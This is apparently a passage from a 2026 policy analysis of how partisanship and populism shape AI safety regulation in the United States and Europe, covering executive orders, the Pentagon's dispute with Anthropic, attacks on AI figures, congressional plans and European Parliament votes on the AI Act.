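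An experiment of this kind measures a reaction over a few minutes, and the effects that Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared within two months. A panel survey would better show whether a campaign has a lasting effect. Annenberg's researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026. If they interviewed the same people again now that the midterms are over, they could see who had changed their view of AI regulation, who had changed party, and which change came first.

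## What happens to safety rules when they belong to one party

Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation, but Trump revoked the existing federal rules on his first day back in office in January 2025. Republican leaders saw those rules as Joe Biden's. When a safety rule is associated with one party, the other has a reason to repeal it, mock the people behind it, blame them when someone turns violent, and vote against the next one. But sometimes a rule passes only because one party has adopted it as its own.

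### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report to the government that they were doing so, how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. They did not need permission to release it, so the requirement was about as mild as the one in California's later law, which uses the same threshold.

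In their July 2024 platform, Republicans nevertheless promised to repeal this "dangerous" order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Parts of it did deal with discrimination and workers' rights, which gave Republicans something to object to. But Trump revoked the whole order, along with dozens of Biden's other actions, which ended the reporting duty after less than 15 months. Biden had kept Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies. A new president could have cancelled either order just as easily, but Democrats had not campaigned against Trump's.

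The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, survived in a different form. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign models, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models, and kept working with the renamed center. Much of the testing that safety advocates valued continued, but only because Lutnick allowed it and the companies were willing.

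Partisanship was not the only cause of the change. Britain's Labour government removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in February 2025. In *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the host recalls that he was one of only four members of Canada's 30-person AI strategy task force who focused on safety. Governments of different kinds were turning towards growth, and a second Democratic administration might have relaxed its rules too, though it would have been unlikely to scrap them on its first day.

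Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing rebuilt only a small part of what he had removed.

### "Doomers", "woke AI" and effective altruism

Vice President JD Vance set the new administration's tone at a Paris summit in February 2025, when he said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Officials and investors close to Trump have since used labels such as "doomer" and "woke" for people who disagree. "Doomer" suggests that a warning comes from a gloomy temperament, and "woke" links it to older disputes about race and gender. Either label lets a politician dismiss a proposal, such as one for outside audits, without explaining what is wrong with it.

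David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known charges against a company. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on why he feared the technology he was helping to build. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was frightening people into passing rules that would suit it. He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He also accused it of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

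Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later that start-ups were among his most important customers, so he had no reason to harm them. He said, correctly, that SB 53, the California law his company had supported, spared small developers, and added that Anthropic agreed with much of Trump's AI plan. Sacks also had a point, since such a law costs Anthropic less than it costs some of its rivals. But this bears on Anthropic's motives, not on whether the law is good, and Sacks's fellow venture capitalists also had money at stake.

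### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Four months later, the labels appeared in a dispute over a military contract. Anthropic had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and refused to drop them in February 2026.

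Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Some of Anthropic's early backers came from that movement, but the two exceptions would have been the same if they had not. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws, which let him bar other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

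The Pentagon says the dispute is about a supplier refusing to supply. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management software, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are considerably broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. Officials also feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, they cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

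The fear is reasonable, since a commander can't stop mid-operation to negotiate with a software company. It is harder to believe the danger was urgent, because the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic says the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and the courts have split on the claim. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the company's two supply chain risk designations as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority decided that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW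 Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The courts split partly because they applied different laws. The one Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers interference by "any person". The majority held that the second law requires no bad intent, but the dissenting judge disagreed. The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, even though they had the same record.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is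 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

A think tank aligned with Trump filed in support of the Pentagon in the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). This should worry anyone who relies on disclosure laws such as California's, which requires companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. Lawyers will advise companies to keep these assessments vague if opponents can quote frank ones against them.

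Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to Adevărul's Romanian account of the dispute, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might well have dropped its exceptions.

### The attacks of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 someone fired at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. A note on the doorstep read "No data centers". Gibson, a Democrat, had just supported a $500 million data centre in a historically Black neighbourhood, where residents feared more pollution after earlier industrial contamination. He said the attacker had fired at least 15 rounds, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. Police called the shooting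 targeted but gave no details of a suspect or motive at the time, as Wu reported in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’*.

Four days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors say he carried a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", threatened AI executives and urged others to kill. Two days after the attack, two people in their twenties allegedly shot at Altman's door. Jasmine Sun wrote in jasmi.news the next day that much less was known about these two. Nobody was hurt in the three attacks.

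Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against AI's dangers and had acted in a mental health crisis, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports. His writings suggest that fear of AI shaped what he did, but they don't show whether he would have become violent if he had been well.

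Safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. It was harder for PauseAI to distance itself from the attack, because Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum about two years earlier. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. It said none of them explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous".

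Others were soon blamed too. Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker profile of him, published that week, might have played a part, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. A federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Sun thought violence was an "expected consequence" of the more inflammatory rhetoric, but she did not hold safety campaigners or journalists responsible.

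Opponents of regulation can argue that anyone who says AI may kill everybody is inviting someone to stop it by force. That argument would also apply to Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the warnings could be true even if they do provoke violence. It is a fair objection to some of the language, such as Moreno-Gama's description of executives as psychopaths in an essay before the attack.

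The violence doesn't seem to have set back either cause. The next month, Steve Bannon and dozens of pastors asked Trump to require testing of AI models. In August, Gibson's own council voted 23 to 1 for a moratorium on data centres (McDaniel, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*). One reason may be that the attacks were hard to blame on one party, since Gibson is a Democrat and critics of AI come from both parties. If AI safety became a purely Democratic cause, Republicans would find it much easier to blame Democrats for the next attack.

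### Democratic majorities and a Republican president

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If every member votes, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a Trump veto.

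The FRONTIER Act shows how a bill can lose its bipartisan support just as one party gains power. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes, which include new duties for companies that use AI to build better AI. In January she will no longer need Republican votes to pass the bill in the House, but it will still need some Republican support to pass the Senate or override a veto.

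Democrats don't agree on one plan either. Crowell & Moring lists a proposal by Ted Lieu of California to let the homeland security secretary shut down AI systems that cause certain catastrophes, and one by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia for a federal process to test models. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants a ban on superintelligence and an independent safety agency. If Democrats know Trump will veto their bills, they may prefer the most popular bill to the one most likely to become law.

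Congress can investigate without the president's signature. "They are going to need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote on election night. But many of the promises collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Hearings about him could expose lax export controls without revealing how laboratories test their models. Democrats have also said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. That could be more useful for safety rules, because a committee can demand internal test results that no federal law makes companies publish.

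A committee chair cannot force the administration to comply, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) notes. The White House counsel has already warned Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality". AI companies would have fewer grounds to refuse, because they cannot claim executive privilege.

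Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee that would bring work on AI together. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it because it would take work from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee of both houses, but he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A new committee could build expertise, though select committees often have no power to send bills to the floor.

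A party may also hold hearings instead of passing laws. In September, Jeffries said that Congress must "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). That month, an AI program built by one of his staff produced a memo recommending "hearings/oversight" instead of a bill (Mesa, *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, 2026). His office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material. The memo is not evidence of what Jeffries intends, but hearings are tempting because a party can hold them without agreeing on a text or compromising with anyone.

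Safety advocates are trying to prevent this. More than 50 groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, wrote to Schumer and Jeffries two days after the election. They asked for committee chairs who would support binding rules, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. Writing to Democratic leaders made sense because Democrats will choose the chairs, but it also makes it easier for Republicans to treat AI safety as a Democratic issue.

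Some Republicans don't want to give up AI safety as an issue. In a November memo, the Alliance for a Better Future urged the party to win back voters' trust on AI, but Republicans could try to do that with cheaper electricity or protections for children, without adopting safety rules for frontier models. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House deals with safety more directly. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-chairs it with two Democrats, and its members plan to help write bills and investigate AI incidents.

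Export controls are the most likely exception to the deadlock. Jeffries and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, both support adding limits on chip sales to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find awkward to veto. Republican leaders tried to use the defence bill in the same way in 2025 to override state AI laws. This method works best for measures that both parties can describe as national security, and compulsory tests of whether models can help with biological weapons might qualify.

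### The case for a party that owns the issue

Years of bipartisan discussion produced very little. In 2023, Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, held nine private forums on AI with executives, researchers and union leaders. They published a roadmap in May 2024, but it didn't require companies to do anything, and Congress passed no frontier safety law.

States where one party governs have done more. Democratic legislatures and governors enacted the frontier AI laws in California and New York. In Utah, where Republicans govern, a similar bill died after the White House objected. Democrats won full control of six more states in November and now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, by Lau and colleagues' count. They also won attorney general races in five states, including Texas and Ohio, and attorneys general can enforce state laws without federal approval.

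Control by one party can even help a bipartisan bill. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill is before Ted Cruz's Senate committee, and as chair he decides which bills reach a vote. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who wants developers to report safety incidents promptly, is expected to replace him in January. The bill may therefore need a Democratic majority to reach a vote, even though it has a Republican author.

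Laws that one party passes alone can survive after the other party wins power. No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law of 2010. Republicans tried to repeal much of it in 2017, when they held the presidency and both houses of Congress, but fell just short in the Senate. In 2025, however, they cut many of the clean-energy subsidies that Democrats had passed alone three years earlier.

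An AI safety law would be at more risk than a health insurance law in one respect, because millions of people know they would lose their insurance, but nobody can tell whether a safety test has saved their life. But it would also be harder to repeal. Republicans attacked both earlier laws through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and applies to taxes and spending. That procedure wouldn't normally cover a duty to test models, so opponents would normally need 60 votes to repeal it.

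### Which rules survive a change of power

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can end it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Biden's reporting duty | The next president | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| Agency office with no law of its own | US AI Safety Institute | The administration | Lutnick renamed it and changed its mission |
| Voluntary accord | White House Accord of September 2026 | Any company that signed it | No company faces a fine for leaving |
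| State law | California's SB 53 | The state legislature, a court, or Congress by overriding it | In force since January 2026 |
| Contract term | Anthropic's limits on military use | The company, or a customer that goes elsewhere | Anthropic kept the limits and lost the customer |

A federal statute would be the hardest kind of rule to remove, but a hostile administration can decline to enforce it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by law in 2010, and in February 2025 Trump administration officials ordered its staff to stop most of their work. A safety law would be less vulnerable to this if state attorneys general could also enforce it or injured people could sue.

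State laws don't depend on who is president, but legislators can give in to pressure, as Colorado's did, and Congress could still override the state laws on frontier models. State laws are also less useful if a company can satisfy them with a vague document.

Terms that a company writes into its contracts can survive an election, because no politician can repeal them. But they bind only the customers who sign, and the company can change them. The appeals court's ruling has also made them riskier to keep. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. A Democratic administration could use that power too, against a company whose terms it disliked, unless the full court or Congress takes it away.

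Executive orders remain the fastest way to act, and Democrats may be tempted to rely on them again. A Democratic president elected in 2028 could try to restore Biden's reporting requirement on the first day in office, and the next Republican president could revoke it just as quickly.

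## Populist parties and AI rules outside the United States

In the European Parliament, left-wing populists want stricter AI rules, while right-wing populists have recently asked for looser ones, so there is no close counterpart to the alliance between Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. Members from 27 countries have voted there on the same AI laws, and those votes make their parties easier to compare than speeches would.

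### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that helps choose between job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose models. Companies that train one with more than 10^25 computing operations normally have to test it, reduce any severe risks and report serious incidents. Only this part resembles the safety rules in California and New York, so a member's vote on the whole law is weak evidence of their view of frontier models.

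The European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In Identity and Democracy, then the main far-right group, 41 of the 53 members who voted supported it. In The Left, 21 of 29 opposed it.

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) shows that Jordan Bardella, then president of France's National Rally, and every party colleague who took part voted for the EU's AI Act. The members from Alternative for Germany (AfD), including Christine Anderson and Maximilian Krah, all abstained. Manon Aubry and Leïla Chaibi of France Unbowed, a left-wing populist party, voted against it.

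These positions had changed since June 2023, when Parliament voted on its opening position for negotiations with national governments. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* page for that vote, only two of the 36 Left members who voted opposed it, while 17 of 49 in Identity and Democracy supported it. The 2023 text would have completely banned AI for biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features. The final law only limits how police use it. That change probably lost the law votes on the left and may have gained it some on the right, though roll-call records don't include members' reasons.

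### The Omnibus

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved the "Omnibus", a package that delays parts of the AI Act. Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as health, education and recruitment will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reports that lawmakers said the technical standards companies need were not ready. The package also bans AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced such images.

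The delays do not cover the duties for the most capable general-purpose models. *Plenary round-up* (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026), a summary from Parliament's research service, describes the act's core provisions as unaffected. The vote is therefore better evidence of parties' views on AI regulation in general than of their views on catastrophic risk.

Identity and Democracy had dissolved by then. National Rally now sits with Patriots for Europe, and AfD sits with the smaller Europe of Sovereign Nations. The table combines the 2024 figures with those in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

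| Group | Populist members include | AI Act, March 2024 (for / against / abstained) | Omnibus, June 2026 (for / against / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | France Unbowed | 4 / 21 / 4 | 8 / 31 / 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Brothers of Italy | 38 / 8 / 13 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
| Identity and Democracy | National Rally, AfD | 41 / 1 / 11 | Dissolved in 2024 |
| Patriots for Europe | National Rally | Did not exist | 20 / 6 / 51 |
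| Europe of Sovereign Nations | AfD | Did not exist | 0 / 0 / 22 |

These groups also contain parties that few people would call populist, such as Nordic socialists in The Left and Flemish nationalists in the ECR. But the vote totals still limit how some populist parties can have voted. All the AfD members who took part in the Omnibus vote must have abstained, because their whole group did. National Rally won 30 of France's 81 seats in 2024, but only seven French members voted for the package, so at most seven National Rally members can have supported it.

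The Left voted against both the law that created the duties and the law that delayed them. Those votes are consistent if its members thought the first law too weak and the second weaker still. According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, The Left and the Greens said during the debate that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the AI Act. Both groups welcomed the ban on sexual images, and most Greens voted for the package.

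The right-wing groups abstained for the opposite reason. Piotr Müller, a Polish member, said the ECR would abstain because the package did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations also wanted more simplification. The ECR had earlier backed the package with reservations, as its *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators* explains, and Müller had called for "a genuine cultural shift towards simplification and less bureaucracy."

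The ECR differs sharply from Bannon on regulating AI before release. One of its amendments would have specified that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, according to Pisonero Hernàndez in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. The act already exempts much of this work. Bannon wants the government to test models before release. Parliament never voted on the amendment because a large majority had already accepted the compromise.

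The Patriots also asked Parliament to reject the agreement altogether, and lost by 468 votes to 135. The group has 85 members, so at least 50 of the 135 votes came from outside it. Some may have come from members who thought the package too lax, which would mean that people with opposite aims voted together to stop it, as in the American fight over preemption. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that French Socialists voted against the negotiated text at the decisive stage, although they largely abstained on the final vote.

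The European Commission proposed the delays and the centre passed them, so it would be wrong to blame populists. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led work on the package, told Parliament, "We have over-regulated Europe." But the centre-right can also form a majority with right-wing populists. In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, the Greens/EFA group accuses the European People's Party, the largest centre-right group, of using far-right support to hold up the talks. That is an opponent's account, and most of the far right did not vote for the final package.

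### Populists in government

Giorgia Meloni, who leads Brothers of Italy, has been Italy's prime minister since October 2022. She has argued for keeping humans in control of AI, and invited Pope Francis to speak about it at the 2024 G7 summit. But her government was less strict in negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 it joined France and Germany in proposing that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The proposal was hardly populist, since centrist and centre-left leaders governed France and Germany, and both countries had AI start-ups to protect. Brothers of Italy still voted for the AI Act, which kept binding duties for these models.

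Italy then passed its own AI law, Law 132 of 2025, which the Senate approved by 77 votes to 55. People who cause harm by spreading deepfakes can go to prison for one to five years, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Employers must tell workers when they use AI, and judges must make their own decisions rather than leave them to AI. The law also provides for up to €1 billion of investment in AI and related technologies. It expressly adds no duties for developers of AI models beyond those in the AI Act, so it is closer to Ron DeSantis's proposals for families than to the Humans First letter.

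Javier Milei, Argentina's president since December 2023, has been much friendlier to the industry. He fits Mudde's definition of a populist, but the corrupt elite he attacks is "the caste", his name for politicians and those who live off the state. In this account, technology investors are on the people's side, unlike regulators. In May 2024 he met Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in California and invited them to invest in Argentina.

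Argentine President Javier Milei's main economic law passed the Senate in June 2024 only after the vice-president broke a 36–36 tie. It offers large investments in technology and several other industries tax, customs and currency advantages that are guaranteed for 30 years. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for an Argentine data centre that could cost up to $25 billion. The guarantee doesn't cover safety rules, so a later government could still require companies to test their models, but it might hesitate to upset investors Argentina had worked hard to attract.

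Milei and Meloni show that populists in power can treat AI companies very differently. Being in government also did not reliably predict how a party voted on the AI Act. Meloni's Brothers of Italy and members of Fidesz, which then governed Hungary, voted for the law, but so did National Rally, which was in opposition. Spain's Vox, AfD and the members of Italy's Five Star Movement, all in opposition, abstained. Charlie Weimers and Johan Nissinen of the Sweden Democrats, whose party was keeping Sweden's government in office, voted against the law.

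### What the public wants

Populist parties that want fewer AI rules do not seem to be following public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India.

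In the survey's conjoint experiment, people chose between pairs of proposals that varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, relied on governments or technology firms, and were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% versus 44%). That gap was about four times as large as the gaps between governments and firms and between national and international proposals.

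The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but this does not show that people there have no preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China may care more about growth driven by technology, but they did not test this.

Opinion varied more between countries on who should regulate AI. Germans, Britons, Americans and the Chinese preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People in five of the countries favoured international rules over national ones, but the Chinese favoured national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

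Some of the results fit a populist account of AI. Elite respondents, whom Lundgren and Tallberg define as people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, cared less than other respondents about putting safety before innovation. But people's trust in technology firms, their trust in government and their position between left and right made no significant difference to whether they wanted regulation. People who thought AI was risky, and those who knew more about it, were more likely to want it regulated.

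The survey is limited evidence about safety rules. Its questions covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so "safety" did not specifically mean preventing a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. The survey also has no separate results for people who vote for populist parties.

The experiment by Battiston and colleagues has the same gap. The effects on its 3,701 German and 3,738 Italian participants did not differ significantly from those on its American participants. Its finding that left-wing and right-wing participants reacted alike could hide differences between parties, because an AfD voter and a mainstream conservative can both place themselves on the right.

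Of the few people who went on to sign a petition across the three countries, 52% chose the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one, which was closest to Milei's position. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same signing rate in the whole population would produce 3.3 million signatures in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. That assumes everyone would receive the same invitation and respond as the participants did, but a party would notice even a fraction of that many signatures.

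### Why European populists may differ

No study appears to have tested why Europe's right-wing populists have not campaigned for AI rules as Bannon has, so the explanations are hypotheses. The most plausible is that they already have Brussels as an elite to attack. An American populist can present regulation as the people's defence against Silicon Valley, but a European nationalist may see the regulator as the more distant and arrogant power. Szczepanski reports that after negotiators agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026, the Patriots complained that Brussels was still trapped in a mindset of excessive regulation.

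National Rally's vote for the AI Act counts against a simple version of this explanation, because the act came from the EU too. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who favour international cooperation, even if it means giving up some sovereignty, are more supportive of international AI rules. That fits the explanation, since nationalists tend to put sovereignty first, but it does not show what motivates their parties. Researchers could test the explanation by describing the same testing requirement to voters as either a national law or an EU one, and comparing how supporters of each party react.

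Because the leading AI companies are mostly American, Europe's nationalists might want to restrain foreign firms that take jobs and data, or they might want looser rules so that European firms can catch up. The ECR makes the second kind of argument when it complains that regulation is holding back European companies. Some of these parties also have supporters in the American AI industry. Musk publicly backed the AfD before Germany's February 2025 election, though there is no evidence that his support affected the party's votes on AI.

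Another possible reason is that AI money is less visible in European elections. French law forbids companies to fund parties or campaigns, and Italy caps what any donor can give a party at €100,000 a year. Alex Bores ran as the candidate an AI super PAC was spending millions to defeat, which a French politician could not do. This explanation works less well for Germany, which sets no limit on donations to parties.

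Right-wing populists in Europe may have passed over AI because other issues win them more votes. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research finding that promises to protect workers had less effect when the threat was automation or AI than when it was immigration or offshoring. Parties such as National Rally and AfD already campaign on immigration, so AI would have to win them votes that immigration does not. However, American populists face the same competition between issues, so this cannot by itself explain why some of them took up AI and their European counterparts did not.
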